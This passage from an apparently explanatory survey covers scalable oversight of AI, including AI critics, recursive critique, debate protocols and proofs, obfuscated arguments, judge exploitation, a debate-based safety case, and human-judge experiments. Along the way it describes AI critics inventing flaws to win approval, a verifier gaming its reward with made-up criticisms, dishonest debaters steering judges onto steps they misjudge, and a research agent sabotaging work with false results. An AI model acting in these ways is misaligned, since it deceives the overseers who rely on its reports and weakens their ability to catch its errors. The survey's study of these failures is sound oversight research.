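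Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but seldom added any. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer, so they seem to have helped mainly by removing bad criticisms.

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on training answers, mostly not code, that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so for 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comparison is hard to interpret because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Some raters may also have believed false criticisms, and these answers had no planted errors to check the critiques against.

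The researchers didn't train a new model on the assisted ratings, so they had to assume that catching more bugs would lead to better models. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), no leading AI lab had been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production as of October 2026.

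### Invented flaws

An invented flaw leads the supervisor to reject something correct. If people reward criticisms that convince them, training can encourage invented flaws, just as it can encourage polished wrong answers. The incentive is even stronger when the critic is rewarded for winning arguments.

The risk grows as answers improve. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct, and a critic describes a real flaw in 80% of the wrong ones and an invented flaw in 20% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it makes 80 real objections and 180 invented ones. The table shows what happens to supervisors who would otherwise approve every answer:

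| Supervisor | Model's accuracy | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes every objection | 90% | 80 | 180 |
| Accepts 90% of real objections and 10% of invented ones | 90% | 72 | 18 |
| Accepts 90% of real objections and 10% of invented ones | 98% | 14 | 20 |

The supervisor who believes every objection would have made fewer mistakes without the critic. A supervisor who checks the objections makes fewer mistakes with the critic's help, but once the model is 98% accurate, even this supervisor does slightly better by ignoring the critic. For critics to stay useful as models improve, they have to invent fewer flaws, or supervisors have to get better at dismissing the invented ones.

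Training can benefit in all three cases, because wrong answers lose approval at a higher rate than correct ones. But training would also favor answers that are hard to criticize, including vague ones.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They often seemed to notice an error without changing their own rating.

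If supervisors all read the same critique, their errors might also become less independent. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a research paper rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. Its original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is far too little data to establish an effect, but if a shared critique does make ratings more similar, agreement among the raters is weaker evidence that they are right.

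### Critiques of critiques

Another AI could check the critic's objections. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to find flaws in mathematical proofs and score them. At first they rewarded it only for matching experts' scores, so it could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing flaws that didn't exist. They then trained a second model, the meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of the verifier's criticisms, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

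The average quality of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the scores stayed equally accurate. But the meta-verifier gave these quality ratings, so the verifier may partly have learned what the meta-verifier rates highly rather than how to write better criticisms. The evidence that the whole system worked is stronger, because experts marked the proofs of a model trained against the verifier. That model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using many rounds of checking and revision.

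Shao and colleagues argue that checking a reported flaw is easier than finding one. If so, checking a critique of a critique might be easier still. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with 32 graduates and multiple-choice exam questions. Some participants answered a question, others critiqued these answers by comparing two of them and giving their own, and others compared two of those critiques.

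On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% for first answers to 83% for critiques and 91% for critiques of critiques. Much of the gain came from pooling several people's work, since a majority vote among five first answers scored 82% with about the same total effort as a critique of critiques. On an English reading test, critiques of critiques scored 60.9%, and a vote among ordinary critiques scored 60.8% with the same total effort.

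In a second experiment, AI models (versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 or 72 billion parameters) wrote the answers and critiques, and people gave only the final verdict. The table shows how often people were right:

| Task and AI model | No help | Reading AI answers | Also reading AI critiques | Also reading AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
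| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

Reading two AI answers helped a lot, and people scored 2 to 7 points higher than the answers they read. Further levels made little consistent difference, and the third level lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. Each figure is based on only 64 questions and has a standard error of about six points, so most of the differences between the last three columns could be due to chance.

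Wen, Lou and colleagues also left out every question that the AI always got right or always got wrong. A supervisor most needs help with the questions the AI always gets wrong, because critiques from the same AI are likely to repeat the mistake. In a separate test without people, a 14-billion-parameter model gave the right answer 98% of the time after reading two correct answers, 56% after reading one correct and one wrong answer, and 1% after reading two wrong ones. Critiques of critiques were barely more accurate when both inputs were wrong. These are small models by 2026 standards, but the test shows that further levels of critique can preserve a shared error.

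### Which claims can a supervisor check?

With a critique, a supervisor can judge a claim about one part of an answer instead of relying on an overall impression. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the tasks on which this should work best. In these tasks, a short proof, such as a counterexample, a failed test or a contradiction, can show that a wrong answer is wrong. A person can check the proof by reading only a small part of the answer.

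In their mathematics benchmark, AI models critique each other's answers, and people rule only on objections that a panel of AI judges can't agree on. If a person correctly confirms an objection, the answer is wrong, but an answer with no successful objections may still have errors that these critics missed. A critic can also win by showing that an answer leaves out steps or is too obscure to check. This rule might have helped against the tangled programs that fooled evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study of RLHF.

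Critics can make their claims easier to check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs its AI critic to quote the exact text it disputes, explain why the step fails and show how the failure affects the conclusion. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One scientist called an AI's criticism among the most damaging in all the reviews because it exposed an inconsistency within the paper and required no outside knowledge. Another confirmed that an AI had found a physiologically impossible heart rate, caused by numbers in the wrong order.

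Criticism of a study's design is harder to check, and AI critics are less reliable at it. *Tampered ML* (2026) gave leading models pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed only in one planted flaw. The models often failed to pick the sounder proposal, and their choice depended partly on which one they saw first. Real proposals may have several flaws and come with no sound version for comparison.

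The officials with the flood report could confirm B's objection that a table adds up wrongly. But if B objects that the report uses the wrong model of river flow, the objection may be no easier for them to judge than the report. They could ask for smaller claims that support the objection, but these may be just as hard to judge. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a plan for solving climate change. The plan may depend on difficult economic questions, and those depend on predictions about the effects of climate change.

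The officials could also let C answer the objection and B reply. This would turn the critique into a debate, which *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests with AI judges.

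## Why should debate favour the true answer, and when would it fail?

If C answers B's objection to the flood report, the officials have two AIs that disagree about a model of river flow. Irving and colleagues hope the officials can still find out which one is right, because each AI gains by exposing the other's mistakes, and the two can keep narrowing their disagreement until it concerns something an official can check.

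### The game

The two debaters are usually named Alice and Bob. The judge might be told to pick "the agent who said the most useful true thing", and when one debater wins, the other loses. Alice and Bob can be copies of one network that trains against itself, which is how the program AlphaZero learned to play Go.

Suppose two debaters are asked where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice now switched to Hawaii, she would lose, because Bali was a good enough counter to Alaska. The debate stays short because it follows a single path through all the possible arguments. That path is good evidence about the whole question only if both debaters choose their best reply at every turn.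 Similarly, a novice who can't evaluate professional Go players' moves can still tell who is stronger by counting the score at the end.

Irving and colleagues let each debater choose which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Most experiments instead assign one debater a wrong answer to see whether the judge catches it.

The original debate paper claims that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The hope is that both debaters will therefore tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither player can do better by changing only their own). The paper treats this as an empirical claim that could hold for some judges and questions and fail for others. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026), a formal study of debate between superhuman AIs, points out that the original paper mentions the zero-sum game but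 does not analyze it.

### Settling 1,024 steps by checking one

The claim that debate favours the true answer is easiest to believe for a long calculation. Suppose the calculation starts with 1 and multiplies by 3 in each of 1,024 steps, keeping only the last two digits. The correct result is 81, but Alice claims it is 61. The judge has time to do only one multiplication.

Irving and colleagues describe a procedure for such cases. Alice has to state the number halfway through the calculation, and Bob says which half contains an error. Alice then states the number halfway through that half, and so on.

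| Round | Disputed steps | Midpoint | Alice's number | Correct number | Half that Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1,024 | 512 | 41 | 41 | Second |
| 2 | 512 to 1,024 | 768 | 21 | 61 | First |
| 3 | 512 to 768 | 640 | 01 | 01 | Second |
| 4 | 640 to 768 | 704 | 81 | 81 | Second |
| 5 | 704 to 768 | 736 | 41 | 21 | First |
| 6 | 704 to 736 | 720 | 01 | 01 | Second |
| 7 | 720 to 736 | 728 | 61 | 61 | Second |
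| 8 | 728 to 736 | 732 | 81 | 41 | First |
| 9 | 728 to 732 | 730 | 49 | 49 | Second |
| 10 | 730 to 732 | 731 | 47 | 47 | Second |

After ten rounds, only one step is in dispute. Both debaters accept that the number after step 731 is 47, and Alice has said that the next number is 81. The judge works out that 47 × 3 = 141, which ends in 41, and rules for Bob.

Alice could not have hidden her error by choosing other midpoints. In every round, the debaters agree on the number at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the number at its end. If Alice's midpoint is wrong, the first half contains an error, and if it is right, the second half does. If she had originally given the correct result, she could have stated the correct midpoint every time, and Bob would have ended up disputing a correct step.

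Each extra round doubles the length of calculation that the judge can settle, so 30 rounds are enough for about a billion steps.

### What the complexity theorem proves

Irving and colleagues generalize this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI proposes a solution and H only has to check it, the pair can handle the larger class NP. Adding an opponent who may reply gives questions of the form

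there is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1

Here q is the question, x is Alice's statement and y is Bob's reply. Alice wins if she can find a statement that H accepts whatever Bob says next. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include perfect play in a Go game with a limit on its length and counting all the primes below a very large number.

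By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. Optimal play is a strong condition because the debaters may need exponential computation to find their best moves. The theorem also assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and don't expect trained networks to solve all of PSPACE. The result does show that a judge's limited ability need not, in principle, limit what the judge can verify.

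They also tried the game on images of handwritten digits. An AI judge that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. The judge sided with the honest player in 88.9% of these debates. This comparison favours debate, because the judge only had to choose between two digits that the players had named in advance. On the other hand, the liar was counted as the winner if any of the nine wrong digits would have won. When the judge could name any digit and the liar did not have to commit to one, accuracy was 74.4%, still well above 59.4%.

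People judge arguments using words and concepts they may only half understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long in which Alice claims that Lemma 23.8 is the first mistake. Bob replies that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem and a definition. The judge knows none of the terms but might still see that one line follows from the three before it. Alice can't move on to another lemma, because she said this was the *first* mistake. Irving and colleagues expect readers to be uneasy about this example, since a debater might slip in a statement that only looks logical.

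Weighing evidence is harder to reduce to a single step. If a conclusion rests on 20 weak indications, refuting one of them shouldn't decide the debate. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated their confidence in it. They add that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

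### How much the judge has to read

Alice could also write down all 1,024 intermediate results at once and let Bob name one wrong step. Naming a step takes ten bits, one for each of the choices Bob made in the table. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, extend this method, called cross-examination, to any computation that one can write as a circuit, a network of simple operations called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs, and the judge reads Bob's pointer, the disputed output and the two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, that comes to

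log₂(s) + 3 bits

For a circuit with a million gates, the judge needs to read about 23 bits. To settle a debate, the judge can have Alice write out the computation that would decide the winner, then check only the gate that Bob disputes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that the problems debate can efficiently decide are exactly those for which the judge needs to read a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the input. Letting the judge pick bits at random hardly helps.

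They estimate that the judge must read around 20 bits of the transcript for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. But that figure is the minimum for a question whose answer depends on every bit of the input. The upper limit depends on the size of the circuit that would decide the winner. If the circuit had n³ gates, or 10¹⁸ for this input, the formula would give about 63 bits. This is still very little to read, but reading a bit of a transcript may be much easier than understanding what it means.

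The result also requires the debaters to do nearly all the work. Alice's transcript is as long as the whole computation, and the judge, who reads almost none of it, depends on Bob to point to the right place. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the debaters have unlimited computing power and leave open what happens when that power is limited or the judge is a language model.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

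Bob could identify the half containing the error in every round of the 1,024-step debate because he could do the calculation himself. When people played the debaters and the judge in Barnes and Christiano's experiments (*Debate update*, 2020), dishonest debaters found several tricks, such as using an ambiguous term and deciding what it meant only after hearing the honest debater's reply. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop such tricks, and cross-examination solved the problem of ambiguous terms. But a dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that is very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this.

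For example, Alice might claim that a number N is prime when it is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Fast tests can show that N is not prime, but they don't reveal its factors, and no ordinary computer could find them in a reasonable time. Any number that isn't prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so Alice divides the numbers up to √N into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each one, that it contains no factor of N.

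Exactly one of the 1,000 claims is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob has to choose one to dispute, and if he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. If he picks a true claim, Alice's argument survives. Even if he guesses correctly, Alice could divide that claim's range into 1,000 smaller ones and make him guess again.

If the judge accepts "there is a mistake somewhere" as a rebuttal, Bob could use it against every long argument, including correct ones. If the judge insists that Bob locate the mistake and he can't, Alice wins with a false claim, even though she can't defend it in detail.

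Bob can answer this claim by showing the judge one of the fast tests. Honest debaters don't always have such a direct answer. In a 1,000-step argument that a new AI model is safe, an honest debater might recognize from long experience that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the bad step. Barnes and Christiano think obfuscated arguments may also be an important limitation for amplification, which splits up questions in much the same way.

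### Guarantees for debaters with limits

Under the 2018 theorem, an honest debater may need exponential time to win, which a real AI doesn't have. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with far more computing power. The judge does much less work than either debater. In the formal game between debaters Alice and Bob, Alice's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts her answer, and Bob's is the probability that the judge rejects it. The debater with the correct answer can always secure the larger expected payoff while staying within polynomial time.

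The new protocols also cover calculations that involve chance, which the halving procedure cannot handle. Suppose a simulation depends on 20 coin flips and Alice reports that all came up heads. Each flip is plausible on its own, but the chance of the whole sequence is about one in a million. Doubly-efficient debate can prevent this sort of cheating if small errors in the probabilities at individual steps have only a small effect on the result.

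Both guarantees require a procedure of manageable length that settles the question and that the debaters can carry out. Some of its steps may rely on human judgement. For the number N, checking every range would take far too long, so the guarantees don't help Bob find the false claim.

In 2025, researchers proposed prover-estimator debate for arguments like this one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the problem as a dishonest debater forcing an honest opponent to do much harder work. In the new protocol, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, states how likely each is to be true instead of having to locate a flaw. Alice then picks an estimate she considers wrong, and the debate continues on that claim.

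Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims about ranges a probability of 99.9%. Alice gains only by showing that one of these estimates is wrong, but she knows no more than Bob about where the factor lies. Under certain assumptions, the theorem guarantees that an honest debater can win without needing much more computing power than a dishonest one.

The main assumption is stability, meaning that small changes in the estimates don't change the conclusion. Alice's argument about N is not stable. Her conclusion is certain if each of her 1,000 claims is certain, but if each has an independent 99.9% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same change would hardly affect a conclusion that needs only half of 1,000 measurements to be right.

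Requiring stability also rules out some honest arguments. If N really were prime, Alice's 1,000 claims would all be true, but her argument would be just as fragile and she couldn't win with it. She would need to find a more stable argument, and some true conclusions may not have one. Prover-estimator debate therefore makes obfuscated arguments less useful to liars, but it doesn't ensure that every true answer can be defended. Nobody knows how many of the questions that matter in AI safety have stable arguments.

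Irving, who co-wrote the protocol, adds that Alice must know how to answer correctly when Bob or the judge asks about the smaller claims. The debaters also need to be about equally capable. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to work through arguments that Bob can't. Irving expects this to be less of a problem when the two are copies of one model and Bob can see what Alice has seen or thought. He also considers most experiments since 2020 too small to detect obfuscated arguments, so there is little evidence on how common they would be in practice.

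### A judge who gets the last step wrong

All of these protocols end with a step the judge has to get right. A judge who believed that 47 × 3 is 181 would have ruled for Alice in the 1,024-step debate, even though Bob made no mistake.

If Alice knows what the judge gets wrong, she can make the debate end on such a step. She gives correct numbers up to that step, puts in the wrong number that the judge will accept, and calculates correctly from there on. Her final answer is then wrong because of that one step, and the halving procedure leads to it. Suppose the judge would misjudge a random 1% of the steps. If the debate ended on a random step, the judge would be wrong 1% of the time. But the chance that Alice has at least one such step to use among the 1,024 is 1 − 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or more than 99.99%, and longer calculations give her more to choose from.

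The experiment with handwritten digits showed a mild form of this. When the judge saw random pixels, its errors were spread fairly evenly over the digits. In debates, the successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, because a 5 was especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) therefore proposes that researchers rate a form of debate by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) considers judge hacking the default outcome when current models are trained through debate, unless developers restrict the players.

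Irving and colleagues worry most about belief bias in human judges, which is the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other's rebuttal may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest training judges, giving more weight to judges who show less bias, or avoiding questions that people can't judge confidently.

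They also suggest a majority vote among several judges, which helps a great deal if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose again that each judge misjudges 1% of the steps, independently of the others. To fool three judges, Alice needs a step that at least two of them get wrong. Any one step has about a 0.03% chance of this, and the chance that there is at least one such step among the 1,024 is about 26%. With five judges, she needs a step that at least three get wrong, and the chance that one exists drops to about 1%. So it matters more to find judges who make different mistakes than to find many judges. Copies of one AI model would probably make poor judges for this reason.

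Irving divides the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the answer would be acceptable if people could examine every branch of the argument instead of a single path. The second is whether training for debate leads to that answer. Systematic human error could still lead people to a bad answer after examining every branch, and then even perfect debaters don't help. His example is automated safety research, where people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

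Irving has suggested designing protocols that tolerate some of these errors. In a version from 2025, Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on at most a small share, ε, of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that holds up wherever the judge's errors lie, provided their share doesn't exceed ε. Bob can't list all the answers he rejects, so a frozen copy of him decides about each question separately. Testing this copy on sample questions shows whether it rejects too many answers.

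This protects against a judge's errors if they are rare, even when nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong. It's less clear which set of questions the errors should be rare in. A person might be right about 99% of the questions people normally ask, while trained debaters steer the debate toward strange questions that nearly all belong to the other 1%. Developers can see which questions come up in debates, but they may not know how often people get them wrong.

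There is also no obvious way to measure ε by experiment, because nobody has correct answers to compare with the judge's for many of the questions that matter. Developers could ask teams of experts to spend much longer on a sample of questions and count how often their answers differ from the judge's. This would give some idea of ε, but it would miss any errors that the experts share with the judge. Developers could also raise ε until the debates stop producing useful results and then lower it a little. This would give the most protection possible while keeping the debates useful, but it might not be enough.

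A larger ε also has a drawback, because Bob can use his power against true claims too. Suppose the judge can always tell whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. The judge's answers about that program are a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so a dishonest Bob could overrule exactly those, and an honest Alice who had no other proof would lose.

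### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Hilton, Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate to make it honest. Their argument depends on four claims:

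1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent doesn't become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors where it uses the agent.

The first claim needs what Hilton and colleagues call exploration guarantees, meaning assurance that training has tried enough strategies to find good ones. Without them, an agent might avoid strategies that training would reward. Training could also cycle between honesty and lying. Irving and colleagues describe how two debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again.

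The second claim needs a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input to deal with judges' errors. It also has to hold for debaters that play well but not perfectly, while most of the theorems concern perfect play. For the third claim, the company would keep training the agent while using it.

The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. A company might survive a few false research results if it finds them later, but it could not rely on this argument for an agent that could do irreversible harm with one action. Hilton and colleagues present the case as a sketch and identify the research still needed to complete it.

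Researchers disagree about whether anyone could meet such conditions for an AI much more capable than people. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI alignment. Irving was by then chief scientist of Resolution, an organisation that works on aligning superhuman AI. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he did not expect current human institutions, or any that closely resemble them, to be able to meet the conditions. Irving used a hand signal to indicate strong disagreement.

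Yudkowsky warned in 2002 that a sufficiently capable AI might talk a person into doing something dangerous through text alone, a concern that applies directly to debate. Irving and colleagues replied in 2018 that a single short sentence is unlikely to be enough. If the rules keep statements short, a manipulative debater would need several, and its opponent could win by pointing out the manipulation. But they conceded that this defence might not be enough. If debate is safe only because the agents happen to stay honest throughout training, it probably won't withstand a large, sudden change in their behaviour.

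## Do debates help human judges?

Only experiments can show whether people get the last step of a debate right, and the first ones were discouraging.

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested the simplest kind of debate on QuALITY questions. People who knew a passage wrote the most convincing case they could for the right answer and for a wrong one. Judges who had not read the whole passage saw both cases before choosing, and did no better than people who saw no arguments. A second experiment added a round of counter-arguments, and accuracy still didn't improve.

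In the first experiment, judges answered more accurately when they received short extracts that a person had picked from the passage. So they could use evidence from the text, but a pair of arguments helped them little when one was written to mislead them. Years later, Jain and colleagues similarly found that fact-checkers benefited from an AI's search results and quotations but not from arguments for both verdicts.

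The debates lasted only two turns, though, so a debater who misrepresented the passage faced at most one reply. Later experimenters allowed longer debates and relied more on quotations.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues described the first clear success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Their debaters could read the passage and quote from it, while the judge saw only the parts they quoted. Judges could question the debaters and keep a debate going for as long as they liked, though each extra turn slightly lowered their score. In the consultancy baseline, judges could question a single consultant in the same way.

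When people played the debaters and consultants, judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy. This was the study's planned main comparison, and the difference is just significant (p = 0.04), without correction for the study's other comparisons. When GPT-4 played both roles, debate no longer had an advantage, and judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancy.

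GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, versus 3% for human debaters. It was also much worse than people at arguing for a wrong answer, which helps explain why judges did better with an AI consultant than with a human one. That result is only mildly reassuring about consultancy, because a more skilful AI could mislead judges more often.

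Judges' accuracy varied a lot. The two best, both authors of the paper, were correct on all 36 human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. One of them later wrote that more careful judges could have avoided a large share of the errors in debates, but that this did not seem true of consultancy. If so, training judges could help, although the two best judges designed the experiment and are not typical supervisors.

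Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same kind of hidden passage with more capable AI debaters. A tool marked quotations as verified if they matched the passage exactly, so judges could at least trust the quoted words. People who saw only the question and two possible answers chose correctly 60% of the time, while those who read a debate did so 88% of the time. People also did better with debate than with consultancy. AI judges without access to the passage improved from 48% to 76% with debate.

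The experiment also tested the effect of making debaters more persuasive. The researchers strengthened some debaters with best-of-n sampling, which generates several arguments and keeps the one a GPT-4 judge rates most convincing. They had different debaters argue against each other and gave them Elo ratings, as in chess. Judges were more accurate when a highly rated debater argued against a copy of itself than when two weaker debaters argued. The most persuasive debaters had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer.

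Wen and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that training a model for approval made people accept more wrong answers. Khan and colleagues' debaters faced an equally persuasive opponent, and both could quote from a text that better supported the correct answer. Best-of-n sampling also applies fairly mild optimization pressure. A model that trains for a long time against one judge has many more chances to find that judge's weaknesses.

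### How much of the gain comes from the debate itself?

In ordinary consultancy, the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a weak baseline for debate. *Open consultancy* compares it to a one-round debate with one side removed at random, so debate should almost always do better. It is harder to tell whether the debaters' attacks on each other help the judge beyond letting them hear both sides.

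The figures from Michael and colleagues allow a rough estimate. Dishonest human consultants deceived judges 40% of the time. If half the consultants were dishonest, an overall accuracy of 74% means that judges believed the honest ones about 88% of the time. Now suppose that convincingness varies from argument to argument along a bell curve, and that arguments for right answers are on average d standard deviations more convincing than arguments for wrong ones. A judge believes a consultant whose argument is above some threshold. The two rates then give

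d = z(0.88) − z(0.40) ≈ 1.18 + 0.25 = 1.43

where z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the curve below it. If a judge reads one argument of each kind and picks the more convincing one, the chance of being right is

Φ(d/√2) = Φ(1.01) ≈ 84%

where Φ reverses z and turns a point on the curve back into a share.

This matches the accuracy in the human debates, even though the model includes no rebuttals. The closeness of the match may be partly luck, because each figure could easily be off by several points and the model assumes that how convincing one argument is doesn't depend on the other. Rebuttals may well have helped in some debates. But judges could have gained about ten points just from hearing both sides, so debate's lead over consultancy is weak evidence that lies are hard to defend against rebuttal.

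The same figures show that debate helped people resist convincing wrong answers, which matters most for training. Judges accepted 40% of the wrong answers that consultants defended, but chose the wrong answer in only 16% of debates. Debate did not help judges accept right answers, which they rejected about 12% of the time in consultancy and 16% in debate. The average accuracies therefore understate how much debate helped against wrong answers.

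An open consultant would be a tougher baseline. If it were right a share p of the time and judges believed it at the same rates as before, their accuracy would be 0.88p + 0.60(1 − p), which exceeds debate's 84% once p is above about 86%. Judges who always believed the consultant would beat debate once p passed 84%. Someone who only wanted the most accurate verdicts would then have little use for debates with these judges, though a developer might still want debates for training.

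The 16% may be too optimistic for that purpose. Michael and colleagues' debaters had read the passage, and one of them always defended the right answer. When an AI is wrong because it misunderstands a question, a copy of it arguing for the right answer may argue poorly.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues (2025) used claims about COVID-19 instead of short stories, because few people have strong feelings about the plot of a story they haven't read. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. GPT-4o argued using reliable and unreliable web pages that the researchers had collected, so it could cite real misinformation when defending a false claim. Judges read three rounds of argument and could comment after each, but they couldn't open the pages.

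Judges answered correctly about 70.1% of the time after debates, 10.0 points more than after consultancy, in which the consultant took a random side. Judges with mainstream views gained 15.2 points, while skeptics gained 4.7, which was not a significant improvement. The difference between the two groups was not significant either, so these results don't establish that debate works better on people with mainstream views. The mainstream judges had also been somewhat less accurate than the skeptics in consultancy, so they had more room to improve.

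Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives and what turns out to be true (1 or 0), so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges started at about 0.27 in both conditions. Their score improved to 0.231 after debate but worsened to 0.335 after consultancy, where they talked to one consultant, so judges in that condition would have scored better by always saying 50%.

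However, this comparison is flawed because the debate judges were a selected group who had already practiced the task. All 68 people did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged most thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 might also have done better than the full group in a second round of consultancy. It is impossible to tell from the published design how much of the ten points is due to selection and practice.

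### The climate claims and open consultancy

Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, with consultants who chose their own side. The consultants were right 92.5% of the time, but debate still produced more accurate judgements than consultancy, by 3.8 points. On its face, this is a counterexample to the statement by Recchia and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that they knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any method had beaten open consultancy.

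The COVID result is fragile. The experiment had 448 sessions of each kind. At accuracies of around 75%, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 2.9 points, even ignoring that each person judged several claims, so a lead of 3.8 points could easily be chance. GPT-4o, the model in the debates, was also about a year old by then, and people could reasonably disagree about whether it still counted as a leading model.

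A judge who always believed the AI would have scored 92.5% on the climate claims. Judges who caught half of the consultant's errors would beat that score only if they overruled less than about 4% of its correct answers (0.075 × 0.5 / 0.925). The COVID judges, who were wrong after about 30% of debates, were far less accurate than this, though their claims may have been harder. So the climate result weakens the literal statement by Recchia and colleagues, but it gives no reason to think debate made people more reliable than the AI they were judging.

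### Debates with no text behind them

A supervisor will often face two AIs that can't settle their dispute by quoting an agreed text. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied this situation with 507 people, who each took part in one debate or consultancy. The topics were scientific and technical developments that the public knows little about, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and nuclear fusion. For each question, the researchers wrote a true statement and a false one of similar length and detail. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both, in three turns of at most 100 words.

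In one debate, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the government had funded exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. One debater pointed to Concorde, which began commercial service in 1976. The other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist. This debate is easy to judge for someone who remembers Concorde, but other judges have nothing to check the two confident accounts against.

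The 92 people in the main debate condition chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, a significant improvement (p = 0.028 after correction). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The raw changes are hard to compare because the groups started ten points apart, and the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing.

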